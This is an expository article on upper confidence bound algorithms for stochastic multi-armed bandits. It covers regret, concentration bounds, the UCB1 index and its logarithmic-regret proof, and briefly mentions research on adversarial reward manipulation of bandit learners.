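# Upper confidence bound algorithms for stochastic bandits: logarithmic regret and reward manipulation

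## What is a stochastic bandit, and what does regret measure?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options of unknown quality. In each of T rounds, a learner pulls one of K options, known as arms, and receives a numerical reward. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of machines with different payout rates can find the good ones only by playing them. In the stochastic version, each arm's rewards are drawn at random from its own fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the arms are treatments and each patient is a round. Herbert Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952.

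Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms are among the best-known solutions. They score each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is large when the arm has had few pulls, and they pull the arm with the highest score. On any fixed problem, their total loss compared with always pulling the best arm grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This guarantee assumes that the learner sees the real rewards. Someone who can alter them can steer the algorithm towards a bad arm with very little manipulation.

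*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes bandit algorithms that choose news stories, advertisements and treatments, as well as a UCB variant that MoGo, an early strong Go program, used to search game trees. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists more recent deployments at Uber, Expedia and the payments company Adyen. These are mostly contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information about the user before choosing, and they often use exploration rules other than UCB.

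### The model and its regret

The basic model in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) makes three assumptions. First, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. This assumption makes the problem hard. A website, for example, finds out whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but never whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different one. Second, each arm i has a fixed reward distribution with mean μ_i, and every pull of that arm is an independent draw from it. Third, rewards lie between 0 and 1, a restriction that is easy to relax. In the simplest case, the arms are Bernoulli: arm i gives a reward of 1 with probability μ_i and 0 otherwise, so the K means describe the whole problem.

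Let μ⋆ denote the largest of the means. The gap of arm i, Δ_i = μ⋆ − μ_i, is the average reward the learner gives up each time it pulls arm i instead of the best arm. The pull count N_i(t) is the number of times the learner has pulled arm i in the first t rounds. The learner knows its pull counts but not the gaps.

Regret is the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm in every round. If A_t is the arm pulled in round t, and μ(A_t) is its mean, then

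R(T) = T·μ⋆ − E[ μ(A_1) + μ(A_2) + … + μ(A_T) ].

The formula can use mean rewards instead of the rewards actually received because, once the learner chooses A_t, the expected reward in round t is μ(A_t), regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

A more useful form follows in a few lines. Group the rounds by the arm pulled. Arm i contributes its mean N_i(T) times, so the sum inside the expectation equals Σ_i μ_i N_i(T). The learner pulls exactly one arm per round, so the pull counts add up to T, and T·μ⋆ equals Σ_i μ⋆ N_i(T). Subtracting one sum from the other leaves Σ_i (μ⋆ − μ_i) N_i(T), and taking expectations gives

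R(T) = Σ_i Δ_i E[N_i(T)].

The best arm has gap zero, so pulling it adds nothing to the regret. Each pull of an inferior arm adds that arm's gap. To bound an algorithm's regret, it is therefore enough to bound how often it pulls each inferior arm. Regret is linear in T if the learner keeps pulling some inferior arm in a constant share of rounds. It is logarithmic if the expected number of pulls of every inferior arm grows only like log T.

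Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the quantity defined above the pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from regret measured against the total that the best single arm would have paid in the actual run. The second measure is harsher because it also counts luck that the learner could not foresee. Suppose two Bernoulli arms both have mean 0.5. No choice between them can be a mistake, and the pseudo-regret is zero. Over a million rounds, however, the total from either arm has a standard deviation of 500, so the larger total exceeds 500,000 by about 280 on average, and the second measure counts that excess as regret. These random fluctuations are of order √T and swamp anything logarithmic, so the theory of stochastic bandits mostly uses pseudo-regret.

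### Why the best average is not enough

Suppose two Bernoulli arms have means 0.6 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.1. The greedy algorithm pulls each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far.

The first pull of the better arm pays 0 with probability 0.4, and the first pull of the worse arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average always stays above 0 because it includes at least one success. Greedy therefore pulls the worse arm in every remaining round and never collects the data that could correct its estimate of the better arm. The loss is 0.1 per round with probability at least 0.2, so the expected regret after T rounds is at least about 0.02·T, or 20,000 after a million rounds.

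Average regret hides large differences between runs. With probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the better arm returns 1 and the worse arm returns 0 on their first pulls. Greedy then chooses the better arm forever, and its regret stays at 0.1. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with means of 0.9 and 0.1, where greedy still fails with probability at least 0.01, which is enough for linear regret. Greedy can also fail when the arms are related, so that pulling one gives information about others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that it can get stuck permanently on an inferior "decoy" arm with constant probability.

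Foster and Rakhlin trace the greedy algorithm's failure to missing feedback, since its choices determine which rewards it observes. If the learner saw every arm's reward in every round, the better arm's average would recover from a bad start even when the learner wasn't pulling it, and choosing the arm with the highest average would be a sound method.

Greedy can still do well when many arms are nearly as good as the best one. Jedor and colleagues prove a bound on its regret that improves exponentially with the number of such arms, though the bound is vacuous with only two arms. With hundreds of arms, many are close to the best, and greedy soon finds one of them. In their simulations with a short horizon, it beats UCB, which is still trying each arm once or twice. They recommend greedy for many practical problems. That may well be right for short horizons, but they also find that UCB does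 better over long ones, and greedy's linear regret in the two-arm example is proven.

The opposite strategy is to pull both arms equally often. The learner cannot get stuck on the worse arm, and it estimates both means accurately. But over a million rounds it pulls the worse arm 500,000 times, for a regret of 0.1 × 500,000 = 50,000. It keeps splitting its pulls evenly for hundreds of thousands of rounds after it has enough data to tell which arm is better.

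### How far an average can stray from the mean

A learner that wants to stop sampling a bad arm at the right moment has to know how misleading an average can be. That takes an assumption about the noise. A reward X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with noise scale σ if, for every real number η,

E[ exp(η(X − μ)) ] ≤ exp(σ²η²/2).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two sides are equal, so the condition means that the tails are no heavier than those of that normal distribution. The usual models satisfy it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses normal noise with variance 1, so σ = 1. By Hoeffding's lemma, any reward between a and b satisfies the condition with σ = (b − a)/2, so rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy it with σ = 1/2, whatever their distribution.

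Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a statement about averages. Let X̄_n be the average of n independent draws. Then for every u > 0,

P( X̄_n − μ ≥ u ) ≤ exp( −n·u² / (2σ²) ),

and the same bound holds for an average that falls short by u or more. In words: the chance of a given error shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, and the rate depends on the square of the error.

The proof uses the fact that, for any η > 0, the average exceeds μ by at least u exactly when exp(η·Σ(X_s − μ)) is at least exp(ηnu). By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity is at least c > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by c), this has probability at most exp(−ηnu) times the mean of exp(η·Σ(X_s − μ)). The draws are independent, so that mean is a product of n factors, each at most exp(σ²η²/2). The probability is therefore at most exp(−ηnu + nσ²η²/2). Setting η = u/σ² minimizes this bound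 and gives the inequality.

If a learner pulls each of the earlier arms, with means 0.6 and 0.5, 2,000 times, the averages can come out in the wrong order only if the better arm's average is at most 0.55 or the worse arm's is at least 0.55. With σ = 1/2 and u = 0.05, each of these events has probability at most exp(−2 × 2,000 × 0.0025) = exp(−10), about 0.000045. The 2,000 pulls of the worse arm add 200 to the regret. If the learner then commits to the arm with the better average for the rest of a million rounds, this adds at most about 9 more in expectation. The total is then at most about 209, compared with 50,000 for sampling both arms equally throughout.

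Pulling each arm 2,000 times was enough only because the gap was 0.1. With a gap of 0.01, the same calculation bounds the probability of error for each arm by exp(−0.1), or about 0.9, which is too weak to be useful. The learner does not know the gap, so it cannot choose the number of pulls in advance. But it can solve the inequality for u, which shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average overshoots the mean by less than σ·√(2 log(1/δ)/n). This bound does not depend on the gap, and UCB algorithms build their bonus from it.

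Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of draws fixed in advance, but in a bandit problem the number of pulls depends on the rewards. Slivkins gives an example in which an algorithm pulls an arm twice, and pulls it a third time only if both rewards were 0. Whenever that arm has three pulls, its average is 0 or 1/3, even if its true mean is 0.9. The standard solution is to imagine that T rewards are drawn for each arm before the game starts, and that the j-th pull of an arm reveals its j-th reward. The average of an arm's first j rewards then involves a fixed number of draws, so the inequality applies to it. Adding up the failure probabilities for all K arms and all T possible lengths gives a guarantee for every average the algorithm could compute, whatever rule it follows. This multiplies the failure probability by K·T, but the error margin widens only slightly because δ appears inside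 a logarithm.

### ε-greedy and Thompson sampling

The simplest way to fix the greedy algorithm is to force it to explore. The ε-greedy algorithm pulls a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average. With a constant ε, it cannot get stuck on a worse arm, but its regret keeps growing at a steady rate. In the example with ε = 0.1, it pulls the worse arm in at least 5% of rounds, for a regret of at least 5,000 after a million rounds and 5,000 more in each million after that. Decreasing ε reduces this regret. If the learner knows the horizon but not the gaps, Foster and Rakhlin show that a suitable ε gives regret of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives a schedule with logarithmic regret, ε_t = min{1, cK/(d²t)}. The regret is logarithmic because the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so the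 number of random pulls is also of that order. But d must be no larger than the smallest gap, which the learner does not know. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) kept ε fixed in its experiments because an earlier empirical comparison had found no practical advantage in decreasing it.

Thompson sampling, which dates back to the 1933 work on clinical trials, adjusts how much it explores based on the data. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For Bernoulli arms, the version in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts each arm with the uniform distribution, Beta(1,1), then adds one to the first parameter after a success and one to the second after a failure. As *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) clarifies, each draw is a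 plausible mean, not a simulated reward of 0 or 1. In the earlier example where greedy fails, the better arm first returns 0 and the worse arm returns 1. The distributions become Beta(1,2) and Beta(2,1), so Thompson sampling pulls the better arm in the next round with probability 1/6, whereas greedy never pulls it again.

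## How does a UCB algorithm choose its next arm?

After each round, a UCB algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how high each arm's mean could plausibly be given the rewards so far. It then pulls the arm with the highest value, so it explores without choosing arms at random.

### From an error probability to an index

The average of n rewards plus the margin σ·√(2 log(1/δ)/n) exceeds the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 and the margin is √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

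It remains to choose δ. A fixed value such as 1% is fine for a single estimate but bad for a long run, because the learner relies on a fresh set of estimates in every round, and one bad underestimate of the best arm can be enough to keep the learner away from it. So δ has to shrink as the rounds go by. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, chose δ = 1/t⁴. Then log(1/δ) is 4 log t, the margin becomes √(2 log t / n), and the index of arm i after t rounds is

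X̄_i + √(2 log t / N_i(t)),

where X̄_i is the average of the rewards from arm i so far. Auer and colleagues named the algorithm that uses this index UCB1.

The bound uses an error probability as small as 1/t⁴ because the number of pulls is itself random, so the bound has to hold for every average the arm could have after t rounds. At t = 100, this probability is one in a hundred million, which makes the width twice what a 1% error probability would require. Adding up t failure probabilities of 1/t⁴ gives 1/t³, or one in a million at t = 100. The 1/t³ probabilities also have a finite sum over all rounds, however long the run, and the regret proof depends on that.

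The whole algorithm is short:

1. Pull each of the K arms once.
2. After round t, compute the index X̄_i + √(2 log t / N_i(t)) for every arm.
3. In the next round, pull the arm with the highest index, breaking ties in any way.
4. Use the new reward to update that arm's average and count, then return to step 2.

UCB1 needs to know neither the gaps nor the horizon, and it stores only two numbers per arm.

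### One choice, and what follows from it

Suppose a learner starts to use UCB1 with a record of 100 rounds that someone else has already played. Arm A has had 80 pulls and has an average of 0.6. Arm B has had 20 pulls and has an average of 0.5. Since log 100 is about 4.61, the indices are

- for A, 0.6 + √(9.21/80) = 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94;
- for B, 0.5 + √(9.21/20) = 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18.

UCB1 pulls B, although A has the better average. B's index is above 1, the maximum reward, because Hoeffding's inequality does not limit the bound to that maximum. UCB1 does not cap indices at 1 because capping them would only produce ties between arms with few pulls.

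Suppose B's average stays at exactly 0.5 as the learner keeps pulling it. B's index falls to 1.06 at 30 total pulls, 0.99 at 40 and 0.95 at 48. Over the same rounds, A's index rises from 0.939 to 0.948 without any pulls of A, because log t is growing. When B reaches 49 pulls, its index is 0.945 and A's is 0.949, so the learner goes back to A after pulling B 29 times in a row.

A streak that long happens only because the record was so lopsided. If UCB1 had made the choices from the start and the averages had settled at 0.6 and 0.5, it would have divided the first 100 rounds about 61 to 39. In general it pulls whichever arm has the higher index, which lowers that index, so the two indices stay close together. Setting them equal, with the averages held at 0.6 and 0.5, gives the approximate number of pulls that B receives:

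| Rounds played | Pulls of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 880 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1,730 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,490 | 0.25% |

If the true means are also 0.6 and 0.5, 2,490 pulls of B add about 249 to the regret. Pulling each arm 2,000 times and then committing to the one with the better average gives slightly less regret, about 209, but choosing the number 2,000 requires knowing the gap. The table ignores the noise in the averages, so it illustrates typical behaviour but is not a proof. It also shows that UCB1 explores heavily in short runs, with a quarter of its pulls still going to the worse arm after 1,000 rounds.

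### What log t and N_i do

An arm's width shrinks as the learner pulls it and grows slowly while the learner pulls other arms. The width is proportional to √(log t / N_i), so at any given t, the learner needs four times as many pulls of an arm to halve its width. Going from round 100 to round 10,000 doubles log t, which multiplies the width of an arm not pulled in between by only 1.41.

A poor arm is therefore pulled less and less often. Suppose an arm has 100 pulls and an average of 0.1, while the leading arm's index stays at 0.6. The learner tries the poor arm again only when its width reaches 0.5, which requires 2 log t / 100 = 0.25, or log t = 12.5. That happens around round 268,000. If the average is still 0.1 after that pull, the next one comes when log t reaches 12.625, around round 304,000. Each further pull multiplies the required number of rounds by about 1.13. The number of pulls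 therefore grows like log t, which is roughly why the regret is logarithmic.

The log t in the numerator makes an arm's index rise without limit while the arm isn't being pulled, so the learner eventually returns to every arm. Without it, the index would stay fixed between pulls, and an arm that had a bad start could stay below the leader for good. Without N_i in the denominator, all arms would get the same bonus, and the learner would greedily pick the arm with the highest average reward.

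### Optimism

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi derive UCB from a more general rule they call optimism in face of uncertainty. The learner identifies all the environments that are plausible given the data, picks the most favourable one, and takes the action that would be best in it. In a bandit problem, an environment is a list of K means, one for each arm, and the data leave a range of plausible values for each mean. The most favourable environment sets every mean to the top of its range, so the learner pulls the arm whose range has the highest top, which is the UCB rule.

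An optimistic choice can turn out to be right or wrong. In the example, choosing B is right if its true mean is 0.7. After 29 more pulls, B's average will then be somewhere near 0.62 and its index about 1.06, still well above A's. The learner keeps pulling B and earns, on average, 0.1 more per round than it would have earned from A.

Or B's true mean could be 0.5. Then the 29 pulls add 0.1 each to the regret, 2.9 in total, but they also narrow the range for B, which sends the learner back to A. The regret from each pull is also limited, because as long as the confidence bounds hold, the learner pulls an inferior arm only if that arm's gap is at most twice its width. An arm with many pulls has a small width, so if the learner still pulls it, the arm must be nearly as good as the best one.

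A learner that overestimates an arm pulls it and corrects the estimate, but if it underestimates an arm, it avoids that arm and the error stays. The greedy algorithm fails this way when the better of two arms returns 0 on its first pull and the worse one returns 1. In the same situation, UCB1 gives the better arm an index of 1.18 after two rounds and the worse arm 2.18, so it pulls the worse arm next. But the better arm's width then grows while the worse arm's shrinks. Even if the worse arm returned 1 every time, UCB1 would pull the better arm again by round 7.

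Optimism works well here because pulling an arm reveals only that arm's reward. Optimism can do badly in problems where pulling one arm gives information about the others. For example, suppose one arm is known to pay 0, but pulling it would reveal which of the remaining arms is best. That arm never has the highest upper bound, so an optimistic learner never pulls it, even when one pull would save thousands of rounds of trial and error.

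### Other kinds of noise

UCB1's width assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a recipe for other rewards, (α, ψ)-UCB. Here ψ is a convex function that limits how heavy the tails of the noise can be. It has to satisfy

log E[ exp(η(X − μ)) ] ≤ ψ(η) for every η ≥ 0,

and the same with μ − X in place of X − μ. Sub-Gaussian rewards are the case ψ(η) = σ²η²/2. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality goes through almost unchanged. For any η ≥ 0, the probability that the average of n rewards falls short of the mean by more than u is at most exp(−n(ηu − ψ(η))). The best bound comes from the η that makes ηu − ψ(η) as large as possible. That largest value, as a function of u, is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of ψ, written ψ*(u), and the bound becomes exp(−n·ψ*(u)).

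The parameter α sets the error probability at 1/t^α. Setting exp(−n·ψ*(u)) equal to 1/t^α and solving for u gives the width, so the algorithm pulls the arm with the highest value of

X̄_i + (ψ*)⁻¹( α log t / N_i ),

where (ψ*)⁻¹ is the inverse function of ψ*. For sub-Gaussian rewards, η = u/σ² is the best choice and ψ*(u) = u²/(2σ²). The width is then σ·√(2α log t / N_i). UCB1 is the case σ = 1/2 and α = 4. A larger α makes the bounds safer and the exploration more expensive, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's basic regret theorem covers every α above 2.

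Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study what happens when someone alters the rewards of a UCB learner. Their learner uses α = 4.5, which turns the index into

X̄_i + 3σ·√(log t / N_i).

For rewards between 0 and 1, this width is about 6% larger than UCB1's. More importantly, including σ lets the same formula handle normally distributed rewards, which have no upper or lower limit. With σ = 1, an arm with 20 pulls after 100 rounds has a width of 1.44. The learner has to know σ or an upper limit on it, because a σ that is too small makes the widths too narrow to be reliable.

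### log t or log T

Some versions of UCB use log T in the width instead of log t, which makes the learner explore more in the early rounds. If T is a million, log T is 13.8 in every round, whereas log t is 4.6 after 100 rounds and 6.9 after 1,000. The widths with log T are therefore 1.7 times as large after 100 rounds and 1.4 times as large after 1,000, and the two versions give equal widths only in the last round.

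With log T, an arm's index changes only when the learner pulls that arm. The learner therefore returns to a neglected arm only if the indices of the other arms fall to its level, and may never return to an arm whose index has dropped below the leader's true mean. With log t, a neglected arm's index rises until the learner pulls it again.

Using log T requires the learner to know the horizon T in advance. A website that plans to show advertisements indefinitely has no T to put in the formula. Researchers call an algorithm *anytime* if it works without a known horizon, as UCB1 does.

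### How the algorithm took shape

In 1952, Robbins proposed a rule for two arms that fixed its exploration in advance. It reserved a sparse sequence of rounds for each arm, and in all other rounds it pulled the arm with the higher average reward so far. Under this rule, the average reward per round converges to the best arm's mean. But the ideal spacing of the reserved rounds depends on the unknown reward distributions, and the rule gave no way to find it.

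Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, introduced upper confidence bounds to decide from the data when to explore. Their rule first identifies a leader, the arm with the highest average among those that have had at least a certain fixed share of the pulls. The learner then goes through the arms in turn, and on each arm's turn it compares that arm's upper confidence bound with the leader's average. It pulls the arm if the bound is at least as high, and otherwise it pulls the leader. For normal rewards with known σ, the bound is approximately the arm's average plus σ·√(2 log t / N_i). The added term has the same form as UCB1's and is half as large when σ = 1/2.

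Lai and Robbins proved that the regret of this rule grows, in the limit of many rounds, as slowly as that of any rule that does reasonably well on every problem. The proof assumes that the learner knows the family of the reward distributions, such as normal or Bernoulli, and lacks only one parameter per arm. It also gives no guarantee for any particular number of rounds.

This algorithm checks the upper bound of only one arm in each round, so it is not yet what people now call UCB. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit Lai's 1987 paper, *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, with the first UCB index policy, a rule that scores each arm from its own data and pulls the arm with the highest score. Lai assumed a known horizon T. For normal rewards, the numerator in the width is essentially log(T/N_i), so the bonus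 shrinks faster with each pull than it does in UCB1. Lai proved the rule optimal for long horizons, and it also did very well in his simulations with moderate ones. Ren and Zhang complain, with some justification, that the machine-learning papers that later developed similar indices were slow to cite this work.

Auer and colleagues describe Lai and Robbins's indices as hard to compute in general because they can depend on the entire sequence of rewards from an arm. Agrawal (1995), in *Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret*, constructed indices that depend on an arm's rewards only through their average and don't require knowing the horizon in advance. The regret is still logarithmic, although the constant in front of the logarithm is larger in some cases.

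Auer and colleagues derived UCB1 from Agrawal's policy and proved a bound on its regret that holds after any number of rounds. The bound applies to all reward distributions between 0 and 1, so the learner doesn't need to know which family they come from. It also holds when rewards depend on each other, both between arms and between successive rewards of one arm, provided that the expected value of an arm's next reward, given that arm's earlier ones, is always the arm's mean.

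## Why does UCB's regret grow only logarithmically?

The bound that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1 is

R(T) ≤ 8 Σ_{i: Δ_i > 0} (log T)/Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) Σ_j Δ_j.

Only the first part grows with T. The second is a fixed amount, about 4.29 times the sum of the gaps. Since the regret equals Σ_i Δ_i E[N_i(T)], it is enough to show that UCB1 rarely pulls any inferior arm. More exactly, for every arm i with a positive gap,

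E[N_i(T)] ≤ 8 (log T)/Δ_i² + 1 + π²/3.

### The proof

Write w(t, n) = √(2 log t / n) for the width of an arm that has n pulls after t rounds. Let X̄⋆ and N⋆ be the average and the pull count of the best arm. Suppose UCB1 pulls the inferior arm i in round t + 1. Then the index of arm i was at least as high as the index of the best arm:

X̄⋆ + w(t, N⋆) ≤ X̄_i + w(t, N_i).

This requires at least one of three conditions.

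- The learner underestimates the best arm so badly that even its index is no higher than its true mean: X̄⋆ + w(t, N⋆) ≤ μ⋆.
- The learner overestimates arm i by at least a full width: X̄_i ≥ μ_i + w(t, N_i).
- Arm i still has so few pulls that its width exceeds half its gap: w(t, N_i) > Δ_i/2.

To see why, suppose that none of them holds. Then

X̄⋆ + w(t, N⋆) > μ⋆ = μ_i + Δ_i ≥ μ_i + 2w(t, N_i) > X̄_i + w(t, N_i),

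so the best arm has the higher index, and UCB1 would not have pulled arm i.

The width of arm i exceeds Δ_i/2 when √(2 log t / N_i) > Δ_i/2. Squaring and rearranging gives N_i < 8 (log t)/Δ_i². Since t never exceeds T, the width stays at or below Δ_i/2 for the rest of the run once the arm has 8 (log T)/Δ_i² pulls. Let ℓ be this number, rounded up. The proof counts all of the first ℓ pulls of arm i toward the regret. Any later pull requires a misleading average, either of the best arm or of arm i.

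Misleading averages are rare. For a fixed number of pulls n, Hoeffding's inequality with σ = 1/2 bounds the probability that an average is off by w(t, n) in a given direction by

exp(−2n · w(t, n)²) = exp(−4 log t) = 1/t⁴.

The n cancels, which is why the width has N_i under the square root. The actual pull counts N⋆ and N_i are random, but after t rounds each has at most t possible values. Auer and colleagues add up the probabilities for all pairs of values. There are at most t² pairs, and each contributes at most 2/t⁴, so the total for round t is at most 2/t². Since the sum of 1/t² over all rounds is π²/6, the total over all rounds is at most π²/3.

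Misleading averages cause fewer than 3.3 extra pulls of arm i in expectation, however long the learner plays. Adding ℓ, which is at most 8 (log T)/Δ_i² + 1, gives the bound on E[N_i(T)]. Multiplying by Δ_i and summing over the arms gives the theorem.

The constant π²/3 is larger than it has to be. Each of the two misleading averages involves only one arm's pull count, so we can go through the possible counts of each arm separately instead of considering pairs, which gives 2/t³ per round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi do this, and the fixed part of their bound is 2 per inferior arm. The difference hardly matters, since the log T term dominates.

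The logarithm comes from the number of pulls the learner needs to be confident about an arm. Its error probabilities must have a finite sum over all rounds, so they must fall faster than 1/t. The chance of a given error shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls, so the learner can reach an error probability of 1/t⁴ with a number of pulls proportional to log t.

The same argument works beyond UCB1. Krishnamurthy (2025) shows that the proofs for several optimistic algorithms share one structure. Probability appears only in the condition that all estimates stay within their confidence widths with high probability. The rest of each proof uses two short deterministic lemmas. The first shows that widths shrink as pulls accumulate, and the second that if an optimistic learner pulls a bad arm with a small width, at least one of its estimates must be badly wrong. The algorithms covered include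 linear UCB, where arms have features and pulling one gives information about others.

### What the bound amounts to

In the earlier example, where the two arms have means 0.6 and 0.5, suppose T is a million. Then log T is 13.8, so the first part of the bound is 8 × 13.8 / 0.1, or about 1,105, and the second part adds 0.43. UCB1 therefore pulls the worse arm at most about 11,000 times on average, or in 1.1% of the rounds. Another million rounds raise the bound by only 55, whereas the expected regret of ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 grows by at least 5,000 every million rounds.

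The bound is useless for short runs. Always pulling the worse arm loses 0.1 per round on this problem, so no algorithm's regret can exceed 0.1·T. The theorem's bound of 80 log T + 0.43 is smaller than that only when T exceeds about 7,100.

Even in long runs, UCB1's regret is far below its guarantee. Setting the two indices equal, with the averages held at the true means, gave about 2,490 pulls of the worse arm after a million rounds, for a regret of 249. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) prove in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* that this method is accurate in the long run. On any fixed problem with at least one inferior arm, the regret of UCB1 divided by 2 (log T) Σ 1/Δ_i tends to 1. In the example this expression is 276, a quarter of the theorem's bound of 1,105. It is slightly above 249 because it ignores the better arm's confidence width, which is small but not zero.

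The factor of four arises because the proof allows for an inferior arm whose average is a full width w too high. Its index can then be as high as μ_i + 2w, so UCB1 is guaranteed to stop pulling it only once w has shrunk to half the gap. In a typical run, the average is close to μ_i and the index is close to μ_i + w, so the pulls nearly stop once w equals the whole gap. Shrinking w from the whole gap to half of it takes four times as many pulls.

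All of these figures are averages over runs. A single run can go much worse, and how often that happens is a separate matter.

### Small gaps

In the theorem, the gap is in the denominator, so the bound is largest when the arms are hardest to tell apart. Each pull of an inferior arm adds Δ_i to the regret, and the learner may need a number of pulls proportional to 1/Δ_i² to rule the arm out, so the arm's total contribution is proportional to 1/Δ_i. The bound therefore goes to infinity as the gap goes to zero. This makes no sense as an estimate of the loss, because confusing two arms with nearly equal means loses almost no reward.

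The table below covers two arms and a million rounds. The values in the last column come from setting the indices equal and ignoring the noise in the averages, as before.

| Gap | Bound from the theorem | Regret of always pulling the worse arm | Approximate regret of UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 223 | 500,000 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 1,106 | 100,000 | 249 |
| 0.01 | 11,052 | 10,000 | 1,140 |
| 0.001 | 110,524 | 1,000 | 433 |

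The bound is larger than the trivial one at a gap of 0.01, and over a hundred times larger at a gap of 0.001.

Combining the two bounds removes the problem. Choose any cut-off D > 0 and split the inferior arms by their gaps. An arm with a gap below D costs less than D per pull, and all such arms together receive at most T pulls, so they add at most D·T to the regret. An arm with a gap of D or more adds at most 8 (log T)/D + 4.29, by the theorem and because no gap exceeds 1. There are fewer than K of these, so

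R(T) ≤ D·T + 8K (log T)/D + 4.29K.

A large D makes the first term large and a small D makes the second one large. They are equal when D = √(8K (log T)/T), and then

R(T) ≤ 2√(8KT log T) + 4.29K,

or roughly 5.7 √(KT log T). This bound does not mention the gaps at all. It holds for every bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1, and apart from the logarithm it is of the best possible order. It also grows more slowly than the T^(2/3) of an ε-greedy algorithm tuned to the horizon.

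For two arms and a million rounds, the formula gives a bound of about 29,700. A direct argument gives a tighter one, because with only one gap the regret is at most the smaller of Δ·T and 8 (log T)/Δ + 4.29Δ. These are equal at a gap of about 0.0105, so the regret can't exceed about 10,500 whatever the means are. The approximation in the last column of the table peaks at just under 1,200, at a gap of about 0.007, so the gap-free bound is also very loose.

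UCB's regret is eventually logarithmic in T when the arms' means stay fixed. If the means are instead the worst possible for a given T, the guarantee is only of order √(KT log T). The two results are consistent because the gap between means that makes the regret bound largest shrinks roughly like 1/√T, so the worst problem changes with the horizon.

### How large the bonus has to be

The 2 under the square root in UCB1's width can be generalized to a constant ρ, which makes the width √(ρ log t / N_i). With rewards between 0 and 1, ρ equals α/2 in the notation of (α, ψ)-UCB.

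When the proof is repeated with ρ, it allows 4ρ (log T)/Δ_i² pulls of arm i, so a smaller ρ reduces this term. But the bound on the probability that an average is off by a full width becomes 1/t^(2ρ). Adding this up over the t possible pull counts gives t/t^(2ρ), and the sum of these terms over all rounds is finite only if ρ is above 1. The condition α > 2 in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's basic theorem comes from this requirement.

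A tighter bound on the error probability lowers the requirement on ρ. Adding up t separate probabilities overcounts, because the average after 1,000 pulls is almost the same as the average after 1,001. The "peeling" argument groups the possible pull counts into blocks, each longer than the one before by a constant factor, and uses a single bound for the probability of an error anywhere in a block. There are only about log t blocks, so the total is about (log t)/t^(2ρ), and the regret is logarithmic for every ρ above 1/2.

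The regret can grow as a power of T when ρ is below 1/2, so the threshold is not a weakness of the proof. For ρ between 0 and 1/2, Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, proved that the regret is at most of order T^(1−2ρ), up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. They also proved that for any ε > 0 there is a problem on which it grows faster than T^(1−2ρ−ε). With ρ = 1/4, for example, the regret can grow roughly like √T on a fixed problem.

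Their bad problem has two arms. Arm A is Bernoulli with mean 1/2, and arm B always pays exactly 1/2 − Δ. B's average never changes, so its index is always above 1/2 − Δ. Once A has had ρ (log T)/Δ pulls, its bonus is at most √Δ for the rest of the run. If its average at that point is below 1/2 − Δ − √Δ, its index stays below B's and the learner never pulls A again. For small Δ, the probability of such a bad start is roughly 1/T^(2ρ). The learner then loses Δ in almost all of the T rounds, so bad starts contribute about Δ·T^(1−2ρ) to the expected regret.

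With ρ = 0.1, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the critical number of pulls is 14. The learner permanently stops choosing A if at most one of A's first 14 rewards is a 1, which has probability 15/16,384, or about 0.09%. Each such run loses almost 100,000, so these runs add about 92 to the expected regret. When A's average stays close to 1/2, the learner loses only about 14. An experimenter who tried this setting a few hundred times would probably never see a failure, and would conclude that the small bonus was excellent.

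At ρ = 0 there is no bonus, so the algorithm is greedy. The exponent 1 − 2ρ becomes 1, which matches the greedy algorithm's linear regret.

A small bonus can work well when each arm's reward is constant, because there is no noise to guard against. Salomon and colleagues show that the regret with two arms is then at most ρ (log T)/Δ + 1 for any positive ρ, so dividing ρ by ten divides this bound by about ten. They also prove that no policy can always match the better of two given policies by exploiting the properties of the problem. An algorithm therefore cannot, in general, detect from the data whether a problem is easy and choose its bonus accordingly.

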